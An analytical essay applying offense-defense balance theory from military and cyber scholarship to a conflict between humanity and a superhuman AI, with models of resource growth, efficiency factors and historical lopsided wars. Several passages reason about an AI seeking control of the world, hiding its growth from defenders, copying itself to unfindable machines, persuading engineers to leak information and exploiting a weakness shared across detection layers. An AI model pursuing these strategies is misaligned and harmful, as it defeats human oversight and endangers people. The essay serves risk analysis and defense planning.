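The lead in the first contest is only nine units, so the difference form gives the smaller side a decent chance despite odds of ten to one. In the last contest, a 10 percent lead is a hundred units, and the larger side almost always wins. A superhuman attacker with vast resources is far ahead in both ratio and difference, but the difference form gives the defender a much smaller chance. Suppose each unit of defense offsets three units of attack, the defender has 100 units and the attacker has 100,000. Raising the offset from three to six multiplies the defender's chance by about 160,000, but that chance is still a decimal that begins with more than 1,700 zeros. At the same 1,000 to 1, the basic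 ratio form gave the defender a 0.6 percent chance.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on uniform terrain, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to fit conflicts in which the losers have refuges, information is poor and the winner tires or gets distracted. Humanity seems to have refuges, since its eight billion people are spread across the planet. But an AI that can copy itself may not tire, and even under the difference form the losers keep a meaningful share only against attackers of modest size. A side that invests nothing keeps a 7 percent share against 66 units of attack and essentially nothing against 1,000.

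Hirshleifer argues that an army gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. He cites Trevor Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which found a curve that is steepest near equal strength. This evidence is useful for comparing forces of similar size, but it can't show how quickly the weaker side's chance of winning vanishes when it is outmatched by hundreds or thousands to one.

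The difference form also allows one side to give up. Under the ratio form, a side that invests nothing loses everything to any opponent who invests anything, so in Hirshleifer's model neither side ever invests nothing. In one of his examples of the difference form, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first invests about 66 units, the second invests nothing and keeps about 7 percent of the prize, and neither would gain by changing its investment. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, extend the analysis to any number of contestants and find that, unless noise is low, at most one of them invests. If the defender invests nothing, the cost ratio is undefined, because its denominator is the defender's spending.

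These models are a poor guide to whether people should surrender to an AI. The weaker side in Hirshleifer's example gives up because it cares less, and people would presumably care a lot about their own survival. The value of surrender also depends on whether the 7 percent is a chance of winning or a share of the prize. Hirshleifer allows both readings, and he defends the second by noting that it takes a victor a lot of effort to find and extract every last spoil. An AI that wanted the whole planet, and had the resources to take it, might not mind the effort.

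### A rich attacker need not spend what it has

In all these examples the attacker invests whatever it can afford. But an attacker that wants a profit stops spending when further effort costs more than it brings in, however rich it is. Majumdar and Chavan model a race in which the attacker has an unlimited budget, pays for its search in advance, and earns money for as long as its break-in lasts. They show that some finite level of defense still makes spending nothing the attacker's best choice. Deterrence depends on the product of two speeds, how fast the defender finds flaws before an attack and how fast it repairs the damage afterward.

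Suppose a break-in earns the attacker $1,000 a day, and each $100 it commits to searching for a flaw adds a tenth of a discovery per day to its search rate. The attacker stays away if the defender takes an average of one day to find the flaw and one day to end a successful break-in. If a break-in earns $100,000 a day, the product of the defender's two speeds must be a hundred times higher to keep the attacker away, which the defender could achieve by averaging 2.4 hours on each job. The attacker's wealth does not change this requirement. If the defender reaches only a quarter of the required product, the attacker's most profitable level of spending gives it a 50 percent chance of breaking in.

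Ordinary companies survive among far richer organizations partly because they aren't worth attacking. A foreign intelligence service could break into almost any small firm but has no reason to break into most of them. This kind of deterrence protects much less against an AI that seeks control of the world, because the prize is enormous and the attack may take few of the AI's resources. In the model, the defender needs more defense when the prize is larger or when search takes fewer resources.

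### How much time a better balance buys

Up to this point the attacker's resources have been fixed, whereas an AI might acquire computers and money quickly. Suppose its power doubles every T months. It can afford to win when its power reaches the balance, so an attacker that starts level with the defender crosses a balance of 8 after three doublings, or 12 months if T is four. If the defenders multiply the balance by k, the attacker needs log₂(k) more doublings, and the crossing comes later by

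T·log₂(k).

The delay does not depend on the starting balance. Going from 3 to 30 buys as much time as going from 300 to 3,000.

| Improvement in the balance | Delay if power doubles every four months | Delay if power doubles every week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 1 week |
| 10 times | 13 months | 3 weeks |
| 100 times | 27 months | 7 weeks |
| 1,000 times | 40 months | 10 weeks |

Against an attacker whose resources double every four months, defenders would have to improve the offense-defense balance tenfold for each additional 13 months they want to hold out. Five more years would require a balance about 33,000 times better. If the attacker's resources doubled every week, the required multiple would have 79 digits.

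In a noisy contest, the crossing marks even odds, and the attacker's chance of winning rises gradually before and after it. With θ at 3 in the basic contest, an attacker with a power of 1 already wins a quarter of the time. An AI that refused to attack until it had a 99 percent chance of winning would have to wait until its power reached 297, about 27 months after the even point if power doubles every four months. A balance more favorable to defense delays every level of odds by the same amount, so defenders gain the same extra time whether the attacker is reckless or cautious.

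How long a given balance protects the defender depends on how fast the attacker's power grows relative to the defender's. If the attacker's resources double every four months and the defender's every year, the attacker's relative power doubles every six months, and a tenfold better balance adds 20 months of protection instead of 13. If both sides grow at the same rate, relative power stays constant and a balance above it protects the defender indefinitely. The same holds if the defenders can keep improving the balance as fast as the attacker's relative power grows. Even slower improvement helps a lot. Against an attacker whose relative power doubles every four months, a balance that starts at eight times that power lasts a year if nobody improves it, and three years if the defenders double it every six months.

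Slowing the attacker's growth can help the defenders more than any plausible improvement in the balance. If the attacker starts with the same resources as the defenders and the balance is about 1,000, it must double its resources about ten times to overcome that balance. At four months per doubling, the defenders have 40 months. If they could limit the AI's access to chips and money so that each doubling took eight months, they would have 80. To gain the extra 40 months through the balance alone, they would have to improve it another thousandfold.

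If an attacker's power grows faster than exponentially, improving the balance delays it for less time. Suppose the attacker's first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the last, perhaps because the AI uses what it acquires to acquire more, faster. If the attacker starts with a power of 1, improving the balance from 1 to 10 delays it by about ten and a half months. The same tenfold improvement adds about three and a half months from a balance of 32, and only about five weeks from a balance of 1,000. The doubling times add up to 20 months, so no finite balance can hold the attacker off for longer than that.

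The attacker's growth can't continue forever, since chips, electricity and factories run out. Suppose its power levels off at 10,000. Raising the balance from 900 to 9,000 only delays the attacker's success, possibly very briefly, while raising it from 9,000 to 11,000 protects the defender permanently as far as resources are concerned. A modest improvement that passes the limit can therefore be worth more than a tenfold one that falls short of it. Nobody knows where the limit lies for an AI. This reasoning also leaves out limits on attack that hold however much the attacker spends.

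### What a defender could do with the time

In thirteen months, defenders could replace vulnerable software, hire and train people, and perhaps build defensive AI systems, but in three weeks they could mostly just carry out existing plans, such as isolating networks or shutting down data centers. They also benefit from the extra time only if they notice that it is limited, so an AI that hides its growth removes the benefit.

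Extra time helps defenders only if they use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this point about Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that, in cybersecurity, heavy investment by both sides eventually favors the defender. The finding assumes that companies invest. The leading technology companies probably will, and some are already paying for speculative AI defenses, but organizations with weak security may not. If they don't, the balance would not shift in their favor as the attacker's power grew.

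Lohn argues that it matters little whether the cyber balance now favors offense or defense, because the aim in either case is to push it toward defense. That is reasonable advice when the two sides have comparable resources. Against an attacker whose power doubles every few months, it also matters how far defenders can push the balance and how many resources that takes compared with slowing the attacker's growth.

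Some defensive improvements offset far larger increases in the number of attacks than others. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attacks that must get past several defenses before anyone detects them. The most important factor is the defensive speed advantage, which is how fast defenders detect an attack relative to how fast it gets past each defense. A small change in this advantage offsets an exponential change in the number of attacks. For illustration, suppose there are ten layers, and an attack must get past each one before it is detected. If the attack and detection are equally fast, about one attack in 1,000 gets through all ten layers. If detection becomes twice as fast, about one in 59,000 does. The attacker then needs 58 times as many attempts, which takes it almost two years longer if the number it can make doubles every four months.

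Defenders can gain an advantage by slowing an attack as well as by detecting it faster. They can require human approval for risky actions, limit how quickly data leaves a network, or lock accounts after suspicious behavior. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

An attacker can also exploit this sensitivity by using its resources to move faster. In the ten-layer example, an AI that got past each defense twice as fast as the defenders could detect it would succeed about once in 58 tries, 18 times as often as before, without making more attempts. The example also assumes that the layers fail independently. An AI that found one weakness common to all ten would have to win one race instead of ten, and the layers would give the defenders only a fraction of the time they expected.

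## Superior skill: three places to enter it in the accounts

An AI that learns to get past each defense twice as fast has become more skilled without spending more. As with the castle that fell to twenty men with aircraft, a forecaster has to count that improvement as skill, as a lower cost ratio, or as greater power. All three choices give the same forecast if applied consistently, but they give different answers about whether the contest favors offense. Counting the improvement in two places can throw the forecast off by a factor of a thousand.

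### The best attack against the best defense

Glaser and Kaufmann keep skill out of the balance by assuming that both sides act optimally. The ratio compares the best attack available to one side with the best defense available to the other. A garrison that forgets to bar the gate may lose its castle to twenty men, but the cost ratio is still ten, because the garrison could have barred the gate and probably will next time. They wanted the balance to describe the limits that technology and geography set for a state, because its government can plan around those limits but can't count on a rival's blunders.

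Jonathan Shimshoni had objected in 1990 that armies don't simply accept such limits. He thought good commanders behaved like entrepreneurs, using doctrine, planning and new equipment to create advantages, so whether attack was easier than defense depended on who was attacking. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that he had shown the importance of skill, which their theory already counts separately from the balance. In their view, a more skilled army can win even when the balance favors its enemy, but the balance still exists and matters again once the enemy is equally skilled.

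Glaser and Kaufmann read Germany's six-week victory over France in 1940 the same way. They blame Allied mistakes, though someone judging by results would say that tanks and aircraft had made attack easy. The Allies sent their best mobile divisions into Belgium and the Netherlands, while the main German armored force came through the Ardennes forest farther south, where the French line was thin and had few reserves behind it. The same divisions in better positions might have stopped the attack, so the defeat is weak evidence about the offense-defense balance.

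Garfinkel and Dafoe emphasize the role of spending in the same campaign, and they think it plausible that the war would have gone notably better for the defenders if both sides had spent twice as much. France never extended the Maginot Line, its fortifications on the German border, along its border with Belgium, and historical accounts suggest that cost was a significant reason. On this reading, the gap was partly due to France's limited budget, so it counts as part of the offense-defense balance at that level of spending. Both readings can be right, since France could have kept more reserves behind the Ardennes without spending more. But inferring the balance from a defeat requires knowing what the losers could have done with the resources they had.

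Glaser and Kaufmann make an exception for asymmetric access, where one side has a technology that the other could not obtain quickly even with the best possible policy. They count this as part of the balance. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Even with perfectly trained troops and no mistakes, the Soviet Union would still have had no bomb in 1946. The monopoly therefore changed the directional balance, which is the cost ratio when a particular side attacks. Attacking became cheaper for the United States and more expensive for the Soviet Union.

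Whether a superhuman AI is more like the German army of 1940 or the American nuclear monopoly depends on what the defenders could have done about it. If an AI breaks into a hospital through a flaw that the software's maker fixed six months ago, the hospital could have installed the fix, so its loss is like France's in 1940. If the AI uses a flaw that no human engineer would have found, better management would not have found it either. That case looks like the nuclear monopoly, though perhaps only in part, because the hospital might still have taken the simple precaution of keeping its most important machines off the network.

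If an AI really is superhuman at what an attack requires, most of its advantage should be counted as a monopoly, because no training program will teach a security team to think a thousand times faster. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years by building its own bomb, and human defenders might end the AI's monopoly by acquiring an equally capable AI. But Soviet leaders controlled their bomb. If the only AI available to the defenders were another copy of the attacker, they would be worse off, because it might share the attacker's goals.

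A stricter reading of the optimality assumption would count even this skill as part of the balance. If an AI finds a flaw that has been in a program for twenty years, the best possible attack included that flaw all along, and earlier estimates of the cost ratio were too high. But the best possible defense also included repairing the flaw, which nobody knew how to find. On this reading, the ratio describes a war between two perfect players, and neither the AI nor its human opponents are perfect. The assumption is useful only if "best" means the best a particular side could do in the time it has.

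### Choosing the unit

Garfinkel and Dafoe give three ways to measure an investment, by resources used, capabilities obtained or utility given up, and the choice also determines where skill appears. For a ground invasion, they suggest counting capabilities in armored division equivalents, a score that expresses an army's equipment as a number of standard armored divisions. The score captures the quality of the weapons but not of the crews, so it leaves out some skill. To include all of it, a capability unit has to measure what a force can actually do.

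Suppose an AI spends 10 units of money on an attack and its human opponents spend 100 on defense. If both sides were equally skilled, an attacker would need to spend three times as much as the defender, so the symmetric balance is 3. The AI's efficiency factor is 1,000, meaning one unit of its effort is worth 1,000 units of human effort.

In capability units, the AI brings 10,000 units of human-equivalent effort against 100, so its power is 100. The balance is 3, so it has about 33 times the effort a successful attack requires. In dollars, its power is 0.1 because it has a tenth of the humans' money. But it needs only 0.3 units of money where human attackers would need 300, so the balance is 0.003, and 0.1 divided by 0.003 is again about 33. An analyst who keeps skill separate divides a power of 0.1 by a balance of 3 and multiplies the result by 1,000, which also gives about 33.

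| Where the AI's efficiency goes | Power | Balance | How many times over the AI can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into power (capability units) | 100 | 3 | 33 |
| Into the balance (dollars) | 0.1 | 0.003 | 33 |
| Into a separate skill term of 1,000 | 0.1 | 3 | 33 |
| Into power and the balance (an error) | 100 | 0.003 | 33,000 |
| Nowhere (an error) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.03 |

All three correct rows give the same forecast. In the basic Tullock contest, the AI wins about 97 percent of the time. Someone working in dollars would call the contest overwhelmingly offense-dominant, while someone working in capability units would say that defense has a three-to-one advantage but is losing to a much stronger opponent. But they would predict the same outcomes and agree on the ways to stop the AI. They could cut its money from 10 to below 0.3, raise human spending from 100 to above about 3,300, or improve the balance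 by a factor of just over 33, whichever unit they use for it.

Forecasters can easily count the skill factor twice. They might use the measured price of an AI-run intrusion, which is low because the AI is skilled, and then add that the AI has the equivalent of ten thousand engineers, which reflects the same skill. In the example, defenders would then think they need to spend 3.3 million units instead of 3,300, and may reasonably give up. Leaving the factor out is just as bad, because the AI then seems to need 300 units and have only 10.

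Measuring in dollars has a practical advantage when the attacker is an AI, because a tester can record how much computing the AI used to break into a network without knowing how many human hours the work was worth. The cost ratio then already includes the AI's skill. But the ratio goes out of date quickly. If the next model is twice as efficient, the dollar balance falls from 0.003 to 0.0015, even though the defender's locks, software and staff are the same. In capability units, the balance stays at 3 and the change appears in the AI's power, so defenders can see whether their own work is making any difference.

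The efficiency factor is undefined when no amount of human effort would do the job. No sum of money would have bought the Soviet Union a nuclear weapon in 1946, and an AI with a superior kind of intellect might do things that a million people working together could not. Its effort then can't be converted into human effort, so the balance can't be measured in capability units. It can still be measured in dollars, because the AI and the defenders each spend a definite amount. This is a good reason to include asymmetric access in the balance, as Glaser and Kaufmann do.

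Using utility to measure what each side gives up mixes skill with motive. A skilled side gives up less to get a given capability, but so does an unskilled AI whose computers would otherwise stand idle. There is also no agreed way to compare the AI's utility with anyone else's, so a ratio between the two has no clear meaning.

### Attack in both directions

Humans can also attack an AI, for example by seizing the data center it runs on, so humans and the AI have two directional balances, one for each attacker. Glaser and Kaufmann multiply the two to get the compound balance. In one of their examples, the first state can conquer the second by spending half as much as the second does, while the second must spend six times as much as the first, so the compound balance is 1/2 × 6 = 3. If each state instead had to spend three times as much as the other, it would be 3 × 3 = 9.

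A product above 1 means that defending is cheaper than attacking for both sides, even when one of the two balances is below 1. In the first example, defending costs each state a third as much as attacking. The first state pays about 17 cents to offset a dollar of the second's attacking forces and 50 cents to overcome a dollar of its defenses. The second state pays $2 to offset a dollar of the first's attacking forces and $6 to overcome a dollar of its defenses.

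The product of the two balances also determines how wide the range of resource ratios is at which both states are safe. The second state is safe if the first has less than half of the second's resources, and the first is safe if it has more than a sixth of them. Both are therefore safe if the first has between a sixth and a half of the second's resources, and the top of that range is three times the bottom. With balances of 3 and 3, the range runs from a third of the second's resources to three times them, so the top is nine times the bottom.

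The Course Correct also supposes that its mountainous country, Nationplace, might attack the invader, Countryland. Countryland still needs to spend three times as much as Nationplace to take half of Nationplace's land, but Nationplace needs to spend only a sixth as much as Countryland to take half of Countryland's. The compound balance is the product of the two, 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, which is below 1. Nationplace is safe if Countryland has less than three times its resources, while Countryland is safe only if it has more than six times Nationplace's. No division of resources makes both safe, and if Countryland has four or five times as much, each can conquer the other. Countryland can fix this by building border fortifications that raise the balance for Nationplace's attack from 1/6 to 1, which makes the product 3.

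A superhuman AI's efficiency advantage cancels out of the compound balance. Glaser and Kaufmann do not discuss this, but it follows from their definition. Take the earlier example, with a symmetric balance of 3 and an efficiency factor of 1,000, and measure in dollars. When the AI attacks, the balance is 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.003. When humans attack the AI, each dollar it spends on defense is worth a thousand of theirs, so they need 3,000 times its spending. The compound balance is the product, 0.003 × 3,000 = 9, the same as between equally skilled opponents. In general, if b is the symmetric balance and e is the efficiency factor, the compound balance is (b/e) × (b × e) = b².

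A uniform advantage in skill, however large, therefore doesn't change the compound balance. It shifts the range of resources in which both sides are safe. Between equally skilled sides, that range ran from a third of the other side's resources to three times as much. For both to be safe now, the AI must have between about 0.03 and 0.3 percent of the humans' resources, a range just as wide in proportion but a thousand times lower. The AI in the example, with 10 percent, is far above it. So a compound balance of 9 doesn't protect the humans, though it does mean that at some level of AI resources neither side could successfully attack the other.

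The compound balance changes only if the AI's advantage in attack, eₐ, differs from its advantage in defense, e_d. It then becomes b² × e_d/eₐ. The two could differ because the AI's skill may not make it any harder to cut the power to its data center. If b is 3 and the AI is a thousand times as efficient as humans at attacking but no better at defending, the balance is 0.003 when the AI attacks and 3 when the humans attack, so the compound balance is 0.009. If the AI has 10 units and the humans have 100, the AI needs 0.3 units to defeat the humans, who need 30 to defeat the AI. Either side therefore wins if it attacks first and leaves the other unable to respond.

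This is the same situation as Jervis's crisis of 1914. The Course Correct lists a confrontation with a misaligned autonomous system, one whose goals its developers did not intend, as a case where people might feel pressure to strike preemptively. With a symmetric balance of 3, the product drops below 1 once the AI's edge in attack is more than nine times its edge in defense. An AI aware of this would have good reason to copy itself to machines that people can't find. If that made it 10,000 times as efficient as humans at defending, the product would rise to 90, but humans would be no safer because the balance against them would still be 0.003.

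A compound balance covers only one pair of opponents. The Course Correct suggests that the geometric mean might combine several into a figure for a whole system of states. In its example, compound balances of 3 in one conflict and 1/50 in another average about 1/4. It leaves open whether averaging is right, and also mentions a rule that would look for any single conflict favoring offense enough for a rogue AI to exploit. That rule seems better suited to an AI that can choose its victim, since a strong average defense does little to protect the weakest state.

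### Slayton's balance and the cost of Stuxnet

Some scholars deliberately include skill in the balance. Lohn reports that writers on the subject lean toward thinking that cyber conflict favors offense, though without a consensus. Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, rejects that general claim because she thinks any assessment of the balance must specify the organizations, skills and technologies involved. She attributes most of attackers' current success to defenders' poor management and attackers' simpler goals. Glaser and Kaufmann would presumably count the poor management as a matter of skill, as they did with the Allies in 1940, but in Slayton's terms it is part of the balance, at least until defenders improve.

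Slayton's definition includes benefits as well as costs. She compares an attack's value to the attacker, minus its cost, with the defense's value to the defender, minus its cost. Her main case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that the United States and Israel designed to damage Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she puts the attackers' costs at probably hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders' at tens of millions. Both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear program at about $10 billion a year.

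Those figures suggest a ratio of about ten in favor of defense, but they are rough. They would fit costs of $100 million and $90 million, or $900 million and $10 million. They are also estimates of what each side spent, and the attackers may have spent more than they needed to. Stuxnet accomplished little, setting the program back by less than three months according to Slayton's policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). The ratio would have been higher for an attack that stopped the program altogether, if any sum would have been enough.

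If a year's delay is worth $10 billion to the attackers, even two months might be worth well over $1 billion, several times the likely cost. Slayton infers that leaders on neither side were thinking mainly about costs, and warns that a determined adversary may pay whatever a physical attack requires. If an attack costs $100 million and is worth $10 billion, cutting the cost to $10 million raises its net value by less than 1 percent. An AI's efficiency would affect whether it could afford the attack, or how many it could run at once, much more than whether it wanted to attack.

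Brandon Valeriano (2017) reviewed the article in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* and called Stuxnet a likely outlier, an enormous operation against an isolated plant that cheap precautions protected well. He thought Slayton's most important point was that the talent of security professionals deserved more study. Slayton answered that rare events can be worth studying because others may copy them, and pointed to the blackouts that Russian hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Valeriano is right that nobody should apply a ratio of ten to ordinary company networks, which Slayton says attackers can breach fairly cheaply.

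They also disagreed about whether anyone could estimate the chance that a cyber operation will succeed. Valeriano suggested using wargames. Slayton had asked an organizer of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. The organizers kept no count, because recording each attempt would distract the people making them. The organizer also thought the exercises were too artificial to provide good data. Counting attempts is no longer a problem with AI attackers, because a test system can log every command a program issues. But the exercises are still artificial, and real intrusions by an AI may be no better documented than human ones.

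Slayton thinks attack and defense require very similar skills, and notes that one of the best ways to protect a system is to try breaking into it. If that holds for AI, its efficiency factors in cyber attack and cyber defense should be close, and the compound balance between it and human opponents would change little. But she also thinks defenders usually face the more complex task. An AI that handled complexity unusually well might therefore gain more in defense than in attack.

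Stuxnet also shows how hard it would be to reach an efficiency factor of 1,000 for a whole operation. Its greatest expense was intelligence. The attackers needed to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down, so spies had to collect it in person. Suppose an operation costs $300 million, with $180 million for computer work and $120 million for spies. An AI that did the computer work a thousand times more cheaply would cut the total to just over $120 million, an efficiency factor of only about 2.5.

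To reach a factor of 1,000, the AI would have to cut the cost of everything, bringing the total from $300 million to $300,000 or less. It could not do that if it still had to pay for the same spies, but it might not need them. An AI that could persuade an engineer to describe the pressure settings over the telephone would save most of the $120 million as well.

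## What skill and resources have been worth in lopsided contests

The earlier examples used an invented efficiency factor of 1,000. Real contests between very unequal opponents give some idea of what superior resources and skill are worth. The most useful records come from wars between large and small states, the Gulf War of 1991, chess games in which the stronger player starts without a piece, and tests of AI systems that attack or repair software.

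### Wars between strong and weak states

A large advantage in resources does not reliably win wars. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) examined about 200 wars fought between 1800 and 1998 and found that the weaker side won nearly 30 percent of the lopsided ones. It measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because large states have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as lopsided if the stronger side was still ahead by at least five to one, which means at least ten to one before the halving.

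The gap is smaller than it sounds because the measure multiplies people by soldiers. A state with 3.2 times as many of each has a tenfold lead before the halving. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, against 19 million and 256,000 in North Vietnam. It had roughly ten times as many of each, which the formula turns into an advantage of about 50 to one after the halving. The measure also leaves out wealth and technology, which would widen the gap again, so it isn't a ratio of budgets.

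In a later book with the same title, Arreguin-Toft divides a slightly longer list of wars into four periods.

| Period | Wars | Share won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% |

Some of the later upsets were not outright victories, because Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. The Korean War, for example, counts as a success for the weaker side. Even so, he used the same threshold for a lopsided war in every period and the results changed a great deal, so something other than the size of the gap must have changed.

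His own explanation is strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one aims at the enemy's will to fight. He classes guerrilla war as an indirect defense and barbarism, his term for the systematic abuse of civilians, as an indirect attack. When both sides took the same approach, the stronger side won 76 percent of the wars. When the approaches differed, the weaker side won 63 percent, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. He thinks the delay defeats strong states because their leaders and publics expect a quick victory.

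The 63 percent comes from only 22 wars in his published list, and the weaker side won 14 of them. Strategy leaves many recent upsets unexplained. The list contains 19 wars from 1950 onward that he coded for strategy and that count as successes for the weaker side. In 12 of them the two sides took the same approach, which should have favored the stronger side. One of the 12 is the American war in Vietnam, although the article's text says he coded it as a war of opposite approaches. Another is Israel's defeat of its much more populous neighbors in 1967, which seems to owe more to superior skill than to avoiding battle. He also warns that many colonial and civil wars left no record of the forces or strategies used, and that his statistics can show only a correlation.

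### Whether an AI could lose the will to fight

Arreguín-Toft was responding to the political scientist Andrew Mack, who had asked why strong states gave up wars that they weren't losing on the battlefield. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) starts from the premise that guerrillas in a colony cannot invade the country that rules them. The guerrillas are fighting to survive, while the strong state has other projects that compete with the war for money and lives. If the weaker side can avoid being crushed and keep inflicting losses, opposition grows inside the stronger state until its government withdraws.

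France had controlled Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and was losing. Mack notes that the decisive defeat, at Dien Bien Phu, involved only 3 percent of those troops but left the government unable to send more. The United States never had more than a quarter of one percent of its population in Vietnam. In 1968 it beat back the Tet offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, but Washington then refused its generals' request for 200,000 more men.

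These wars are therefore weak evidence about the cost ratio. When a strong state withdraws early, we learn only that victory required more than it was willing to commit, not how much more. Such a state has enormous resources but can use only a small part of them.

An AI has no voters, draft or soldiers' families, but that may not make it immune to this kind of defeat. Mack considered a similar claim of immunity for dictatorships, which can censor the news and suppress protest. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Mack argued that people compete over resources in any political system, and that in a closed one the conflict moves into the ruling elite. His example was Portugal, a dictatorship whose leaders disagreed about whether the country's future lay in its African colonies or in Europe. A late note in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* records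 that after the 1974 coup the new government stopped insisting that the colonies were part of Portugal.

A single AI with one set of goals would have no rival factions, but it would still have other uses for its computers and might drop an attack that wasn't worth the resources. If many AI systems with different goals carried out the attack, rivalries like those in Portuguese politics could arise. Defenders would be unwise to rely on such rivalries, since copies of one model may agree with one another far more than ministers do.

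Mack's argument also depends on how much the stronger side has at stake. He thought white settlers in Africa were a more formidable enemy than the far richer European states they came from, because the settlers faced losing their position altogether and accepted almost no limits on the force they used. An AI that expected people to shut it down if it lost would be in the settlers' position. An AI that only wanted more computing power, and would survive a failed attempt to get it, would be closer to France in Indochina.

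Outside pressure can also end a war. The Dutch gave up Indonesia partly because the United States threatened to cut off their postwar aid. An AI that still relied on people for electricity and new chips would be vulnerable to similar pressure, but less so as it learned to supply itself.

Guerrilla war, the weak side's most successful strategy, depends on the enemy's restraint, because guerrillas leave their homes and families in the enemy's hands. According to Arreguín-Toft, the Boer commanders of 1900 were closely divided on whether to surrender and fought on partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British won after putting Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. In the Caucasus, the Russian army failed for decades against fighters who vanished into the forests of Chechnya. It finally cut down the forests and brought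 up heavy artillery.

Arreguín-Toft adds that brutality usually backfires when the aim is long-term political control, as it did for France in Algeria. That risk would restrain an AI that needed willing workers, but not one that didn't need people. So the weaker side's 30 percent win rate probably overstates human chances against an AI. The 12 percent rate from the early nineteenth century may be closer, since Mack observes that colonial wars in the age of imperial expansion met little opposition at home.

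### Mistakes and technology in the Gulf War

The wars in Arreguín-Toft's list differ in so many ways that skill is hard to isolate. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, tried to isolate it within a single battle. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Of the coalition's 795,000 troops, 240 died, a far lower death rate than in even the most one-sided earlier campaigns. The closest forecast that leading analysts published before the war overestimated the losses by a factor of three, and most overestimated them by a factor of more than ten.

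Biddle argues that the 1991 Gulf War was so lopsided because new American weapons made ordinary mistakes far more damaging than they had ever been. He finds that neither of the common explanations, American technology and Iraqi incompetence, is enough by itself. US Marines in tanks designed in the 1960s lost fewer tanks than the Army did with modern ones, and at the Army's own training center, units with modern tanks usually lose to a well-drilled opponent with simulated Soviet ones. Other armies had fought about as badly as Iraq's without losing by such a wide margin.

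His main evidence is the Battle of 73 Easting. Three American cavalry troops, with 68 armored vehicles, attacked a larger Iraqi brigade in prepared positions during a sandstorm. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armored vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. The defenders made two serious mistakes. They hid their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which were the only landmarks on a flat plain and didn't stop American shells. Their forward observers also sent no warning. After six weeks of air raids, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles, so many were empty when the Americans arrived.

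Researchers had already reconstructed the battle minute by minute on a computer, so they could rerun it under different conditions. In some runs they corrected the Iraqi mistakes. In others they removed the Americans' thermal sights, which worked through the sandstorm, or their control of the air, which had driven the Iraqi crews from their tanks.

| Iraqi mistakes | American forces | American vehicles lost |
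|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the real battle | As in the real battle | 2 |
| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Poor positions only | As in the real battle | about 2 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | almost 50 |
| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Both | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both | Strung out by a poorly managed advance | more than 25 |

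In the simulation of the real battle, the Iraqis lost 86 vehicles and the Americans lost two, a ratio of 43 to one. With both mistakes corrected, the Iraqis lost about 30 and the Americans almost 50, a ratio of 0.6 to one. That ratio is about 70 times better for the Iraqi defenders, though each side had the same weapons as before. The corrections would have required few resources, since soldiers can dig holes themselves and a warning can be a single word over the radio.

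Correcting only one Iraqi mistake achieved almost nothing against tanks with thermal sights. When the Iraqis received a warning but kept their poor positions, American losses stayed at about two. The tanks could destroy the exposed vehicles from farther away than the Iraqi crews could see, even if the crews were ready. Without the sights, the same warning raised American losses from 16 to 39. When the attacker had better equipment, the defense had to be closer to perfect before any single improvement helped.

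An efficiency factor is hard to assign because the American force's advantage over an Iraqi one changed about 70-fold in the simulations when the defenders dug in and posted a working lookout. Against a superhuman attacker, most human defenses might be as vulnerable as the Iraqi positions. A company that repaired nine of its ten weaknesses might be no safer, because the AI would use the tenth. The simulations tested only two defensive mistakes, though, so we can't tell from them how the effect grows with ten.

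Biddle acknowledges that simulation isn't reality, and he uses it only alongside the historical record. The battle also took place on open desert, which suited long-range weapons. The table counts vehicles rather than money. The attackers had fewer vehicles than the defenders, which suggests a cost ratio below one, but an American tank cost much more than an Iraqi one, and the air campaign that emptied the Iraqi tanks cost even more.

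### Chess without a queen

Chess players have long evened up games by removing a piece from the stronger side, which gives a rough measure of skill in material. By convention, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. Differences in rating also correspond to odds, in the same form as the basic Tullock contest. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score a hundred.

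*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 LessWrong essay by the blogger titotal, describes his games against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than the best human players. He was an amateur, but Stockfish started with less material than he did. He lost when this handicap was small and won when it was large enough.

Professionals need a much smaller handicap. In 2016 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 2.5 to 1.5 with handicaps worth roughly a pawn or two. In 2020 it played the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights and lost 5–1. That result suggests a knight was worth more than the difference in skill between a grandmaster and a program that no human could beat on equal terms.

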